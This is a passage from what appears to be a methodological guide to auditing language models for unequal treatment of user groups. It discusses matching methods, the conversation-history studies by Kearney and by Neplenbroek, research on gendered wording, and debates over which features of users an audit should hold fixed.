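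King and Nielsen describe a propensity score matching paradox. As a researcher tightens the caliper, balance improves until the matched data resemble a randomised experiment, then worsens as the researcher discards further data more or less at random. Matching directly on the features avoids this decline for much longer, because it keeps the pairs that are most alike. They found the paradox in two published studies and in nearly all of more than 20 unpublished data sets.

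They also argue that poor balance gives researchers more freedom to choose their results. In one simulation, they fitted 512 regression models to each matched data set and kept the largest estimate, to imitate a researcher who wants to find a large effect. With propensity matching, this estimate moved further from the true effect as the caliper tightened.

Wan replied in 2024 that the remaining differences are due to chance. When the two groups are matched, a man in the first is as likely to be paired with a woman in the second as the reverse, so the differences average out over many pairs. King and Nielsen's measure of imbalance counts every difference as positive, so differences in opposite directions can't cancel. Wan also objects that choosing the largest of 512 estimates would bias any method. *Applied comparison of large‐scale propensity score matching and cardinality matching* supports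 the point about chance with data from a large medical database. Propensity matching left none of 50,391 features out of balance in the full sample, but balance worsened in smaller samples.

King and Nielsen recommend alternatives such as coarsened exact matching, which divides each feature into bins and matches requests that fall in the same bin on every feature. Wan (2026), in *Examining the Efficacy of Coarsened Exact Matching*, objects that requests in the same bin can still differ, as in the bin up to 4, where A's prompts were shorter. Narrower bins reduce these differences but, like narrower topics, leave fewer requests to compare.

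Wan is right that chance differences don't bias an estimate on average over many samples. But an auditor has only one log, and chance differences can be large in a small log, so King and Nielsen's warning still matters. Both arguments support stopping once the groups are balanced instead of tightening the caliper further. The auditor should also choose the final regression before looking at the outcomes, so that they can't pick the one with the largest estimate. King and Nielsen's criticism applies only to matching, so it isn't a reason to avoid using propensity scores for weighting or strata.

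### Matching on text

Real requests are text, so the auditor first has to turn them into features. Keith, Jensen and O'Connor (2020), in *Text and Causal Inference*, divide the methods into two kinds. Researchers who know which features matter can measure them with word lists or a trained classifier, such as one that labels requests by topic. Others use a general summary of the text and hope it captures what matters. Common summaries include word counts, topic models (which find groups of words that often occur together) and embeddings (lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together).

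Errors in topic labels can leave a gap that an auditor could mistake for unequal treatment. In the earlier example, topic explained the whole raw gap of 10.8 points because B sent mostly medical requests and A mostly coding ones. If a classifier mislabels a tenth of the requests on each topic, a gap of about 5 points remains within each label. Among requests labelled medical, nearly a third of A's are actually coding requests, compared with under 3% of B's.

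Mozer and colleagues tested 130 ways of matching text on 3,361 news articles from Fox News and CNN. They combined 26 summaries of the text with five measures of distance, then asked people to rate 505 pairs of articles from 0 (unrelated) to 10 (about the same event). The methods disagreed widely. Together they found 30,647 different pairs, and only one method found each of 23,737 of these. Three of the methods show the trade-off between the number of matches and their quality:

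| Method | Pairs found | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted word counts, compared by cosine distance | 582 | 7.06 |
| Topic model with 30 topics, in 3 bins | 50 | 5.69 |
| Topic model with 10 topics, in 2 bins | 1,605 | 1.41 |

Cosine distance compares the proportions of different words, so a long article can match a short one. Word counts did best here because articles about the same event share names and other distinctive words. The best embedding method scored about 6.4, but it used Word2Vec, a 2013 technique that much better ones have since replaced. Mozer and colleagues advise researchers to run a new evaluation for each kind of text.

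Chatbot requests may need a different kind of similarity. "How do I crush this tablet for my dog?" and "How do I crush this tablet to snort it?" share most of their words, but a model should be much more likely to refuse one of them. An auditor could ask people to rate sample pairs on whether the model has equal reason to refuse both. As with topic labelling, the raters should not see the model's responses. (Text can also reveal the writer's identity, a problem for the section on deciding what should not be balanced away.)

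Detailed summaries also make close matches harder to find, just as narrow topics do, and 13 of the 130 methods found none at all.

Mozer and colleagues also used their best method to study political bias in 13 news outlets. They chose 150 representative articles as a template and found similar articles from each outlet. Before matching, an outlet's apparent bias reflected both the stories it chose and how it told them, much as a raw gap in an audit reflects both what each group requested and how the model treated it. Matching reduced the differences for the most partisan outlets, including Breitbart and the Daily Kos, but most of the differences between outlets remained. An auditor could likewise choose a representative set of requests as a template and match both groups to it. The auditor would then know, before matching, whose experience the adjusted gap will describe.

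### When the methods should agree

If the gap is the same for every kind of request, it doesn't matter how the auditor weights them. If the model had refused B four points more often on both topics, every correctly applied method in the refusal example would have given +4. The methods also agree when both groups have the same mix of requests, because the methods then use the same weights. In either case, the groups must overlap and any equation must have roughly the right shape.

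When the methods disagree, the auditor can apply them all to the same group's requests. In the refusal example, weighting, regression with interactions, and matching with replacement all give +1.1 for B's requests, so the original disagreement came from differences between the two topics. The most informative result is the pair of gaps, +4 and −4, which partly or wholly cancel out in any of the four averages.

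For B's prompts in the prompt-length example, the methods still disagree. The regression with interactions gives −2, while the prompts of length 5 and 7 have no exact match. Changing the weights can't fix this, because A sent no long prompts. If the methods disagree even where the groups overlap, the auditor should check for poor matches, very large weights or a regression equation with the wrong form.

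Agreement has limits as evidence, because an unrecorded difference between the groups' requests could mislead every method in the same way.

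## How topic changed the verdict on conversation histories

Two recent studies disagree about why models give different advice to different groups of users. In *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) found that models' medical, legal and salary advice differed between groups even though every user asked the same questions. Only the conversation before the question differed, and its topic was not recorded. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise with the topic recorded and concluded that it was the main source of the differences.

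In the medication example, "topic" meant the subject of the request, which can justify a different answer. Here it means the subject of an earlier chat. If two people ask what salary to request for the same job, one after discussing luxury holidays and the other after discussing a job search, nothing in those chats justifies giving them different figures.

### The original finding

Kearney and colleagues took 8,011 real conversations from PRISM, a public collection whose participants had given their age, gender, ethnicity and other details. They added a question to the end of each conversation, as if the user had continued it, and gave the whole text to the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 and the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3. They used 534 questions about medicine, law, government benefits, politically charged facts and salaries, which made more than four million prompts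 for each model. A doctor checked the medical questions, such as whether someone with a two-day headache should seek medical care, to make sure the right advice didn't depend on who the patient was.

For yes-or-no questions, the researchers measured the probability that the model would answer "yes". For salaries, they took a single dollar figure. They then fitted a mixed model to the answers to each question. This is a regression that allows for repeated measurements from the same source:

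answer = a + b × (user's group) + c × (other characteristics) + d × (type of conversation) + an offset for each user + an offset for each chatbot in the original conversation

The other characteristics were usually age, gender and ethnicity. Most participants supplied about six conversations, and the offset for each user prevents these from counting as six independent observations.

If b differed significantly from zero, the researchers called the question "sensitive" to that group. Chance alone would make about 5% of questions sensitive. In some subjects, more than half were sensitive to whether the user was Black or white, or a woman or a man. For Llama 3's medical advice, a little under 50% of questions were sensitive to whether the user was Black or white.

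A second regression covered all the questions in a subject, to see whether the differences had a consistent direction. Both models recommended lower salaries to non-white users than to white users, and Llama 3 recommended higher salaries to women than to men. The largest of these differences was just over $400. Both models were also more likely to tell most non-white groups to seek medical attention, and less likely to tell older users to. Qwen3 was less likely to tell non-binary users than men to seek medical attention.

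A question can be sensitive even if the difference is tiny, because 8,011 conversations are enough to detect small shifts in probability. In the paper's charts, the overall differences by gender and ethnicity are roughly 0.1 or less in log-odds, and a difference of 0.1 would move an evenly split answer by about 2.5 percentage points. For medicine and law, the researchers also chose the versions of the questions that the model was most uncertain about, where a small influence is most likely to show.

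The second regression had an offset for each question but not for each user or conversation. If a chat about luxury holidays raises one salary figure, it probably raises the others too, so the confidence intervals may be too narrow.

Kearney and colleagues attributed the differences to hidden inferences about users' identities, based on how the users write. But they didn't analyse which features of the conversations affected the answers. Their regressions adjusted for the broad type of conversation but not its topic. They also didn't adjust for region when they compared ethnic groups, because most of the Black participants came from Africa, which made ethnicity and region hard to separate. A salary gap between Black and white users could therefore be partly due to their having chatted about life in different countries.

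### The topics people had chosen

PRISM's participants chose their own topics. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries to talk to 21 language models in late 2023. They asked each person for two conversations about anything, two about something important to their values and two about something controversial. Kearney and colleagues adjusted for these three types, but topics could still differ within a type, since "something controversial" could mean abortion, immigration or climate change.

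Kirk and colleagues used software to group the opening messages by meaning into 22 topics, though 30% of messages fit none of them. For each topic, they estimated how the chance of raising it varied with gender, age, ethnicity, religion and region of birth. About 11% of the estimates were statistically significant at the 1% level, compared with the 1% expected by chance. Women and non-binary people discussed gender and LGBTQ issues more than men did, older people discussed elections and travel more than younger people, and Americans discussed abortion more than people from any other region.

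Kirk and colleagues had already warned that topic could distort comparisons between groups. If men ask more about aliens, and one model answers those questions poorly, men will rate that model lower than women do, even if both have the same tastes.

The groups still shared many topics. The researchers found that 84% of small clusters of very similar messages came from a set of participants at least as diverse as a random sample. For example, seven religious and seven non-religious people had asked whether God exists. This overlap helps an auditor, but it also limits how much of a gap between groups the choice of topic could explain.

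### How large the gaps were

Neplenbroek and colleagues used PRISM and the Community Alignment Dataset. Zhang, Milli and colleagues gathered the Community Alignment data from people in five countries for *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025). Neplenbroek and colleagues took the 26,521 conversations in English, from 1,220 people in the United States and India. About three-quarters of these began with one of 560 set prompts, such as a request for popular cafés in Pondicherry. Participants wrote the other opening prompts and all later messages themselves.

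The researchers tested Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3.6 27B on 50 questions from each of Kearney and colleagues' five subjects. They recorded the model's answer instead of the probability behind it. If the chance of "yes" rose from 70% to 72%, the original study would register a change but the reanalysis would not, because "yes" would still be the more likely answer. They then averaged the 50 answers in each subject to get one score per conversation.

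The differences between groups remained. Neplenbroek and colleagues made 240 comparisons, one for each combination of model, subject, dataset and personal characteristic. They found significant differences in 136, whereas chance alone would produce two or three.

In the salary comparisons that were significant, the two groups furthest apart differed by $342 on average and $883 at most. For legal advice, the average gap was 0.66 percentage points and the largest 1.30. For benefits, the average was 2.22 points and the largest 4.86. A gap of 2.22 points means a different answer to about one question in 50. These figures overstate the typical difference, since they leave out gaps that weren't significant and compare only the two most distant groups. The gaps in the two studies are therefore fairly similar in size, and the studies differ mainly in how they explain them.

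Answers varied much more between individual conversations than between groups. The average recommended salary differed by up to $20,000 between conversations, and the yes-or-no scores by up to 50 percentage points. The $20,000 figure compares the two most extreme conversations out of thousands, so the typical difference between two users is a better comparison for a gap between group averages. For Gemma's salary advice after PRISM conversations, this typical difference was about $1,500 to $1,700, roughly five times the average group gap.

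### Whether models could tell who was asking

If models adjust their advice to a user's group, they presumably need some information about which group that is. Neplenbroek and colleagues gave Kimi K2.6, a stronger model than the three they had tested for advice, the PRISM conversations and asked it to guess seven characteristics of each user. It answered for 7,481 conversations and refused the rest, which were mostly about controversial topics. The table compares its accuracy with the accuracy of always guessing the most common group:

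| Characteristic | Kimi's guesses | Always guessing the most common group |
|---|---|---|
| English proficiency | 70.4% | 58.9% |
| Gender | 58.6% | 49.8% |
| Religion | 58.8% | 59.9% |
| Marital status | 58.3% | 59.3% |
| Age | 50.5% | 52.8% |
| Ethnicity | 68.4% | 73.2% |
| Education | 33.0% | 59.7% |

(The paper reports these as micro-averaged F1 scores, which equal accuracy when each user gets exactly one label.)

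Kimi did better than the simple rule only on English proficiency and gender. It never guessed that a user was 55 or over.

A model's internal activity can contain information that doesn't appear in its answers, so the researchers trained linear probes on Gemma and Llama. These are simple classifiers that try to predict a user's characteristics from that activity. The best probe scored about 0.7 at choosing between two equally common groups, where guessing would score about 0.5. The models' internal activity therefore contained some information about users' groups, though not much.

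These results make it less plausible that the models identify a user's group and then adjust the advice, but they don't rule it out, because a model that often misidentifies the group can still produce a small gap. Suppose a model recommends $1,500 less to anyone it classifies as group B, and it classifies 60% of B's users and 40% of A's users that way. It would misclassify 40% of users, and its average recommendation would still be $300 lower for group B than for group A.

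### What predicted the advice

Neplenbroek and colleagues then used regression to compare the user's group with other possible influences on the advice, including the topic and the text's emotions, politeness, readability, length and frequency of various word categories. They mainly used ElasticNet, which handles many overlapping features by shrinking their coefficients towards zero. They defined topics using Kirk and colleagues' 22 groups for PRISM and the set opening prompts for the Community Alignment Dataset.

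In the Community Alignment Dataset, topics always had the largest coefficients. Llama recommended higher salaries after conversations about luxury travel and lower ones after conversations about budget travel or looking for a job. The full regression accounted for 77.5% of the variation in Llama's salary recommendations. When users asked about other subjects, the topics that mattered also often had little to do with the question. For example, users who had been talking about pets were more likely to be told to see a doctor.

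The evidence from PRISM is more mixed. This table gives the largest coefficient for any topic and for any personal characteristic in the salary regressions:

| Model | Community Alignment: topic | Community Alignment: personal | PRISM: topic | PRISM: personal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | $4,617 | $96 | $723 | $209 |
| Llama | $4,218 | $84 | $1,445 | $116 |
| Qwen | $2,754 | $76 | $68 | $54 |

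For Qwen on PRISM, topic had only slightly more influence than personal characteristics. Some other features, such as how concrete the language was, had larger coefficients than either. Qwen also had the most significant differences between groups of any model.

Part of the contrast between the datasets probably comes from how finely the researchers recorded topic. Nearly everyone given a set prompt about luxury travel sends the same opening message, while a PRISM topic such as "travel recommendations" covers many different requests. The largest of several hundred coefficients is also likely to be bigger than the largest of 22, even if topics matter equally in both datasets.

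The regressions are good evidence that topic predicts the advice an individual user receives, at least in the Community Alignment Dataset. Two other claims, that topic explains the differences between groups and that the models don't respond to identity, need separate tests.

### Does topic explain the group gap?

A topic can have a large effect on individual users and still contribute little to a group gap. As in Kitagawa's formula, its contribution is roughly its effect multiplied by the difference in how often the two groups discuss it. Suppose that discussing a job search lowers the recommended salary by $1,500, and that 8% of younger users' conversations and 3% of older users' are about one. The topic would then lower the younger group's average by $75 relative to the older group's. To produce a $342 gap by itself, it would have to be about 23 percentage points more common in one group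 than the other. The most common PRISM topic accounts for only about 10% of conversations. Many topics together could still produce a larger gap, or cancel out.

Neplenbroek and colleagues found that younger people in PRISM discussed job searches more often, and they suggest this helps explain why younger users got slightly lower salary recommendations. Kearney and colleagues had earlier found lower recommendations for older users. The two studies used different models, so both results may be right. But the job-search explanation can't account for the age gap Kearney and colleagues found, because it would produce a gap in the opposite direction.

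To test more generally whether topic stood in for group membership, Neplenbroek and colleagues ran the ElasticNet regressions with and without topic. Adding topic reduced the influence of personal characteristics by an average of 15.1%. They took the median change across characteristics for each of 30 combinations of model, subject and dataset, then averaged those medians. If topic had explained nearly all of the group differences, the reduction should have been much larger.

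The 15% is not the share of the gap that topic explains. Even the regressions without topic included word categories that partly reflect what people were talking about, which already removed some of topic's influence. PRISM's broad topics could also miss relevant differences, such as whether someone asked about a luxury hotel or a hostel. Both problems would make topic seem less important than it is. A more direct test would compare each group gap before and after adjusting for topic alone.

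The reduction averages about 9% in PRISM, where participants chose their topics, and 21% in the Community Alignment Dataset, where most of the opening prompts were assigned. People's choice of topics does not easily explain this difference. Neplenbroek and colleagues say the assigned prompts were distributed randomly, in which case the groups would have received different mixes of them only by chance. Adjusting for topic would remove those chance differences. Adding several hundred topics may also change how much ElasticNet shrinks the coefficients. Some of the 15% reduction may therefore have nothing to do with what different groups prefer to discuss.

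If choice of topic caused most of the group gaps, they should be much less common when topics are randomly assigned. Neplenbroek and colleagues found significant differences in about 57% of comparisons (43 of 75) in the Community Alignment Dataset, where most topics were assigned, and 56% (93 of 165) in PRISM, where participants chose. This is only suggestive, because the Community Alignment Dataset has more than three times as many conversations, which makes smaller gaps detectable. Participants also wrote the opening prompts for a quarter of its conversations.

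### Comparing users in pairs

The researchers also compared pairs of users directly. For every pair, they recorded whether the two people belonged to the same group and whether they had discussed the same topic. These are the average differences in the salaries that Gemma recommended after PRISM conversations:

| | Same group | Different groups |
|---|---|---|
| Same topic | $1,483 | $1,508 |
| Different topics | $1,677 | $1,681 |

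When two users had discussed the same topic, the difference between the advice they received was about $170 to $190 smaller. Being in the same group reduced the difference by $25 if the users had discussed the same topic, and by $4 if they hadn't. The other two models also gave more similar advice to users who had discussed the same topic.

This seems to show that group hardly matters, but the test is very insensitive to differences between group averages. Suppose every member of group A gets $342 more than they otherwise would. In pairs where the user from A already had the higher figure, the difference grows. In most of the others it shrinks, so the changes largely cancel out. If the salary figures in each group follow a bell curve with the same spread, the calculation is:

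average difference across groups ≈ average difference within a group × (1 + gap² / (4 × standard deviation²))

For a bell curve, an average difference of $1,483 between two people corresponds to a standard deviation of about $1,314. A $342 gap between groups would raise the average difference by about 1.7%, to $1,508, which is the figure Neplenbroek and colleagues found for users from different groups who had discussed the same topic.

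The exact match is a coincidence, since the table averages over many characteristics and real recommendations won't follow a perfect bell curve. But a $25 difference between pairs is compatible with group gaps of a few hundred dollars among people who discussed the same topic, so the pairwise comparison can't show that topic explains the gaps. If anything, it suggests that some gaps remain within topics, though the topics may be too broad to make the users' conversations alike.

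Even when two users had discussed the same topic, Gemma's recommendations for them differed by about $1,500. Assuming a bell curve again, PRISM's 22 broad topics account for only about a fifth of the variance in the recommendations. The rest must come from something else, such as details of the conversation that the topics don't capture.

### Do the models respond to identity?

Neither study can settle this, because neither used paired prompts. PRISM conversations also rarely mention the user's group, so a model that responds to "I am a Black woman" may have little to respond to in an ordinary chat about recipes.

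The gaps that remain after adjusting for topic could come from identity, writing style, finer differences in subject matter or the chatbot's side of the earlier conversation. Participants in both collections picked the response they liked best and continued from there. In the Community Alignment Dataset, Zhang and colleagues deliberately offered responses that expressed different values, so two people who began with the same assigned prompt could end up with different histories by preferring different answers. In Neplenbroek and colleagues' regressions, features of the chatbot's turns predicted the later advice about as well as features of the user's turns did, which counts against attributing all of the differences to the way users write.

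Neplenbroek and colleagues also told Llama and Qwen to reflect on possible biases and treat all groups fairly. In the PRISM conversations, significant differences on political questions fell from 16 to 9. The number stayed at 18 for salaries and fell only from 15 to 14 for benefits. The salary differences may have persisted because they came from topic, which the instruction didn't mention. But models may also fail to follow such an instruction, so the result is weak evidence about the cause.

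The reanalysis gives good reason to doubt that Kearney and colleagues had measured reactions to identity. It doesn't establish that the models ignore identity, or that topic accounts for most of the difference between groups. (Whether an auditor should adjust for topic at all is a separate question, for the section on deciding what should not be balanced away.)

### What users brought to AI companions

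*When Chatbots Accommodate* also found that content mattered more than demographics on Character.AI and Replika. The researchers sorted each user message into one of five categories, such as asking for help or expressing distress, and each reply into one of seven, such as giving advice or asking a question. They estimated how likely each service was to give each kind of reply to each kind of message.

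To compare content, the researchers used software to divide each service's conversations into two clusters. On Character.AI, one cluster was mostly about coding and the other about relationships, loneliness and mental health. When users' messages showed no sign of vulnerability, Character.AI was 46 percentage points less likely to give advice in the personal conversations than in the coding ones. This is unsurprising, since people with coding problems usually want advice.

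The comparison between content and demographics is also lopsided. The software made the content clusters as distinct as possible, while men and women may talk about many of the same things. The demographic samples were small, with 13 men and 15 women on Replika, and 20 men and 19 women on Character.AI. The audit could easily have missed substantial demographic differences on both services.

The paper did report large differences for GPT-4.1, which the researchers studied in a separate four-week experiment. When users described distress about themselves, GPT-4.1 was 37 percentage points less likely to give advice to those aged 28 to 36 than to younger users. When users asked for help, it was 28 points less likely to give advice to the 28-to-36 group than to younger users, and 30 points less likely than to older users. These three differences remained significant after the researchers corrected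 for 518 comparisons.

The gender differences are less certain. GPT-4.1 was 19 points more likely to agree with women's statements of belief than with men's, and 15 points more likely to give women advice when they asked for help. Neither result was significant after the correction, and chance alone would make about 26 of 518 comparisons significant at the usual 5% threshold.

The researchers compared users separately by age, gender and content, so the demographic differences may reflect what people were talking about. Comparing only replies to messages in the same category removes part of this problem, but "help-seeking" still covers requests as different as help with strict parents and help with a divorce.

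## Deciding what should not be balanced away

Even if the topics of users' earlier chats had explained the whole gap in Neplenbroek and colleagues' study, adjusting for them would only have shown how the gap arose. The gap could still have been unfair, because a past chat about budget travel is no reason to tell someone to ask for a lower salary.

Balancing on a mediator, such as writing style, is one kind of *over-matching* that can hide part of a difference. An auditor can also over-match by balancing on a result of the model's behaviour, such as whether it answered, or by matching on so many details that few comparable requests remain.

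### A gap that disappears within styles

Suppose a chatbot answers 30% of informal requests badly and 10% of other requests badly. Group A writes informally 20% of the time and group B 80%.

| | Informal requests | Other requests | All requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 60 of 200 answered badly (30%) | 80 of 800 answered badly (10%) | 140 of 1,000 answered badly (14%) |
| Group B | 240 of 800 answered badly (30%) | 20 of 200 answered badly (10%) | 260 of 1,000 answered badly (26%) |

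Group B gets bad answers 12 percentage points more often, but there is no gap within either style. An auditor who adjusts for style will report equal treatment.

If the first two columns were labelled "medical" and "coding", with the same numbers, the adjustment would look much more reasonable, because medical questions may be harder to answer well and adjusting for that corrects the comparison. But if the columns are styles, and the informal requests contain the same information as the others, the chatbot is serving B's users worse because of how they write, and the adjustment conceals this. Nobody could tell from the table which case applies, and a larger sample would only estimate the same percentages more precisely.

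In a drug trial, researchers can usually decide what to adjust for by timing. They can adjust for a patient's age because it comes before the drug. Blood pressure measured afterwards may be part of how the drug works, so adjusting for it could remove some of the drug's effect. But people belong to their group long before they write to a chatbot, so their topics and style both come afterwards, and a strict timing rule would allow adjusting for neither. Calling topic a confounder assumes that the groups' different topics shouldn't count against the chatbot.

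The right adjustment therefore depends on the question. The same-request question calls for holding both topic and style fixed, and the question of how B's users fare in practice calls for holding neither fixed. Many auditors will want something in between, which excuses a gap that comes from topic but not one that comes from style. (The objection to adjusting for department at Berkeley was of this kind.)

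### Balancing on what the model did

Suppose groups A and B each send 50 easy requests and 50 hard ones. Answers to easy requests score 9 out of 10 and answers to hard ones score 5. The chatbot answers all of A's requests but refuses B's hard ones. Among the requests it answered, A's average score is 7 and B's is 9. B appears to get better service because its average leaves out the hard requests the chatbot refused.

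Matching on difficulty doesn't fix this. Only the easy requests have answers from both groups, and those answers score 9 in both groups, so the matched gap is zero. If the auditor scores each refusal as 0, B's average falls to 4.5, 2.5 points below A's. B's average would still be lower than A's with any refusal score below 5.

By dropping the refusals, the auditor balanced on whether the model answered, which is itself an outcome. Balancing on anything else that follows the model's first response can cause the same problem, including conversation length and the tone of the user's later messages. If curt replies make B's users give up early, comparing conversations with equal numbers of turns will leave out many of the people the chatbot served worst.

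Looking only at favourable decisions can also produce a false alarm. *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a bank that lends to anyone with at least a 90% chance of repaying. White applicants have either a 95% or a 50% chance, and Black applicants either 99% or 50%. Among those who get loans, White borrowers repay 95% of the time and Black borrowers 99%. The bank seems to have demanded more of Black applicants, although it applied the same 90% threshold to everyone.

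An auditor can avoid both mistakes by reporting refusals and answer quality separately for each level of difficulty. The chatbot's refusal of every hard request from B would then be obvious.

### Matching until little is left

If the auditor matches the 2,000 requests in the style example one-to-one on style, without reusing any, they can form only 200 informal pairs and 200 other pairs, and must discard 600 requests from each group. After matching, half of B's requests are informal, down from 80%. Matching on topic, length and reading level as well would discard still more, and the remaining requests from B would be the ones most like A's. The audit could then find equal treatment because it studied the members of B least likely to have a problem.

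Leavitt explains that better matching can't fully solve this because, when two groups have little in common, no single mix of features represents both well. The researcher can stay within the overlap and describe a small part of each group, or use a broader mix that includes cases one group rarely produces. Letting each group keep its own mix represents both groups, but the comparison no longer holds the other features fixed.

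### Wording associated with women

In 2024, Valentin Hofmann and colleagues reported in *Nature* that language models make "covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect". An auditor who translated every request into standard English before comparing groups would remove any effect of dialect from the audit.

Van Koevering and Field (2026), in *It's How You Ask*, tested a subtler difference in wording. Linguists have found that women, on average, use more hedges ("maybe"), tag questions ("isn't it?"), expressive adjectives ("lovely") and collective words ("we"). They took 427 real requests for help with emails, job applications and resignation letters from WildChat, a public collection of chats. GPT-4 rewrote each request twice, once with more of these features and once with fewer. Van Koevering and Field then gave both versions to GPT-4, Gemma 2 27B, Mistral 7B and a small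 Llama model. Much stronger models have since overtaken all four.

The women-associated wording generally led to plainer documents, with shorter words and simpler sentences. GPT-4's emails and job applications were also less formal. The pattern was weakest for resignation letters, but there were only 27 of those.

In a follow-up, the researchers also told GPT-4 to sign each document with a common woman's or man's name. These are the average reading levels of the job applications, in American school grades:

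| | Woman's name | Man's name |
|---|---|---|
| Women-associated wording | 13.35 | 13.21 |
| Men-associated wording | 13.72 | 13.73 |

Changing the wording shifted the level by about 0.45 of a grade, while changing the name shifted it by less than 0.1. The name had no significant effect on any measure of complexity for any type of document. An audit that only swapped names would have missed the difference due to wording, and an audit that balanced on wording would have removed it.

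Half a school grade is a modest difference, though Van Koevering and Field call the effects of wording large, and a plainer cover letter isn't necessarily worse. When they asked GPT-4 to compare the writers of 105 pairs of documents, it judged them equally competent in 67 pairs, preferred the writer of the men-associated version in 25, and preferred the other writer in 11. Response length didn't differ significantly in the follow-up, although the paper's summary says that women-associated wording led to shorter responses.

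### Do the models just copy the user's style?

A model that imitates its user might write a less formal email because the request was less formal, without reacting to gender. To test this, Van Koevering and Field used regression to predict features of GPT-4's responses from the same features of the prompts. The highest R², the share of the variation in responses that the prompts account for, was 34%, for the number of different words in job applications. For formality, politeness and confidence of tone, it was never above about 8%. The researchers concluded that simple mirroring could not explain the differences.

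A low R² doesn't establish that mirroring fails to explain the gap, because R² depends on everything that makes responses vary, including the task. In the email experiment, the two versions of the prompts differed by about 15 points on a scale of formality, and the responses differed by 2.9 points. If GPT-4 mirrored a fifth of any difference in formality, the responses would differ by 3 points, slightly more than they actually did. Suppose the responses also varied by task with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the prompts' formality varied only between the two versions. The prompts' formality would then account for about 2% of the variation in responses, an R² of 0.02, even though mirroring explained the whole gap.

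The researchers could test this more directly by adding prompt formality to a regression that already includes the wording version and checking how much of the gap remains. They could also check whether the prompt pairs that differ most in formality have the responses that differ most.

The researchers also tested whether hedges and the other added features carried over into the responses and accounted for the differences in complexity. The features did so only partly, and for only a few measures. This evidence is more relevant, but it covers only the four features the researchers counted.

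The politeness results are better evidence against wholesale copying. The women-associated prompts were at least seven times as polite, yet the responses were about equally polite. Longer prompts also tended to get shorter responses.

Mirroring matters if the auditor wants to know whether GPT-4 reacts to the user's gender. If the question is instead whether people who write this way get plainer letters, mirroring is just one explanation of how that happens.

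The researchers also suggest that models may use wording as a proxy for gender. From the internal activity of a small Llama model, they could identify the wording with 98.8% accuracy and the gender of the name with 71.7%, and both signals were clearest in the same layer. But one layer can hold many unrelated kinds of information, and the researchers describe the two signals as largely independent. If GPT-4 had been inferring gender from hedges and acting on it, a woman's name should probably have had some effect too.

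The rewritten prompts may also exaggerate what real users experience. The women-associated email prompts contained nine hedges on average, while only about 5% of full-sentence prompts in WildChat contained any. People rated the women-associated versions 3.35 for realism on a five-point scale, compared with 4.33 for the men-associated versions and 4.37 for real prompts. The models may therefore have been responding partly to how unrealistic the prompts were.

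Evidence from real users is still limited. In *Gendered Prompting and LLM Code Review*, Janzen, Eroglu and colleagues (2026) collected 746 coding prompts from 15 men and 13 women. The women used more personal pronouns and more hedges such as "can you", but the researchers found no difference in the quality of the code that models produced from the two groups' prompts. With only 28 participants, the study could easily have missed a small difference. Code may also leave less room for style than a cover letter does.

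### What counts as an effect of race or gender

If a model reacts to hedging, does that count as reacting to gender? Discrimination researchers have argued for years over the same question about race, because nobody can change a person's race without changing other things about them.

Greiner and Rubin (2011), in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, proposed studying perceived traits rather than actual ones. A researcher can vary what a decision-maker believes about someone's race, and the moment of perception gives the study a clear starting point. Audits that swap names follow this approach. Sen and Wasow (2016), in *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'*, treat race as a collection of elements, some of which researchers can vary separately. On that view, names and dialect are separate elements, so an audit that varies only names does not test the effect of dialect.

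Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, rejects the idea of detecting discrimination by changing the race of otherwise identical people. Calling an action discriminatory both describes and condemns it, so a measured effect alone cannot establish discrimination. Researchers also need an account of what racial categories mean in a society and a moral theory of how people in them should be treated.

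*What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2024) applies this criticism to the choice of controls. Suppose seeing someone as Black leads a prosecutor to assume that the person is poor or has a criminal record. A study that adjusts for those assumptions removes part of the effect of perceived race. The adjustment may still be justified, but only by a view about which people deserve equal treatment. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann complain that researchers often leave that view unstated and present the choice as purely statistical.

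They also doubt that holding "the same behaviour" fixed is always neutral. They cite an experiment in which people were more likely to see a push as violent when a Black person did it. The same problem could arise when an auditor has requests labelled. If raters are quicker to call a message aggressive when it is in African American English, balancing on their labels could hide the same tendency in the model.

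Two recent papers defend causal methods without denying that race is socially constructed. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025) compares race to a colour. Nobody can turn a red object blue without also changing its exact shade, but if a bird pecks at anything red, it still makes sense to say that the bird pecks because the object is red. Race can likewise be a cause even though changing it means changing some of the features that make it up, such as ancestry, appearance or a name. Researchers have to say which of those features they are changing.

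On this account, a researcher can hold a feature fixed even if it is part of gender. Mossé and colleagues imagine a study in which a man and a woman both wear skirts to job interviews. The study would show whether employers treat a man who breaks the norms of dress like a woman who follows them, which may be what the researchers want to know. It wouldn't show how employers treat typical men and women, because clothing is part of gender.

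Leavitt shows how much that choice can matter by reanalysing the campaign experiment, in which Hispanic voters rated recorded speeches from 0 to 1. These are the averages for the speeches that included some Spanish:

| Candidate | American accent | Native accent |
|---|---|---|
| Anglo | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| Hispanic | 0.49 | 0.62 |

When both candidates have the same mix of accents, the effect of the candidate being Hispanic is −0.01. But among real candidates for the House of Representatives who advertised in Spanish, 96% of Anglos had an American accent and 83% of Hispanics had a native one. Weighting each candidate's ratings by those shares gives about 0.60 for the Hispanic candidate and 0.50 for the Anglo, an effect of 0.10. As in the table for informal requests, there is almost no gap within either column but a clear gap overall.

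*Causal Agnosticism About Race* questions these defences, arguing that the conditions for inferring causation often fail in the case of race, so researchers may reasonably withhold judgement on whether race is a cause. But an auditor doesn't need to settle that question. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, Mossé and colleagues, and Leavitt all accept that moral judgements can determine which features a study should hold fixed, and want researchers to state those judgements openly.

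### Controls that hide an unjustified rule

Researchers usually worry about *omitted-variable bias*, which arises when they leave out a relevant difference between groups. The legal scholar Ian Ayres called the opposite problem *included-variable bias*, which arises when they adjust for something that should not excuse a disparity.

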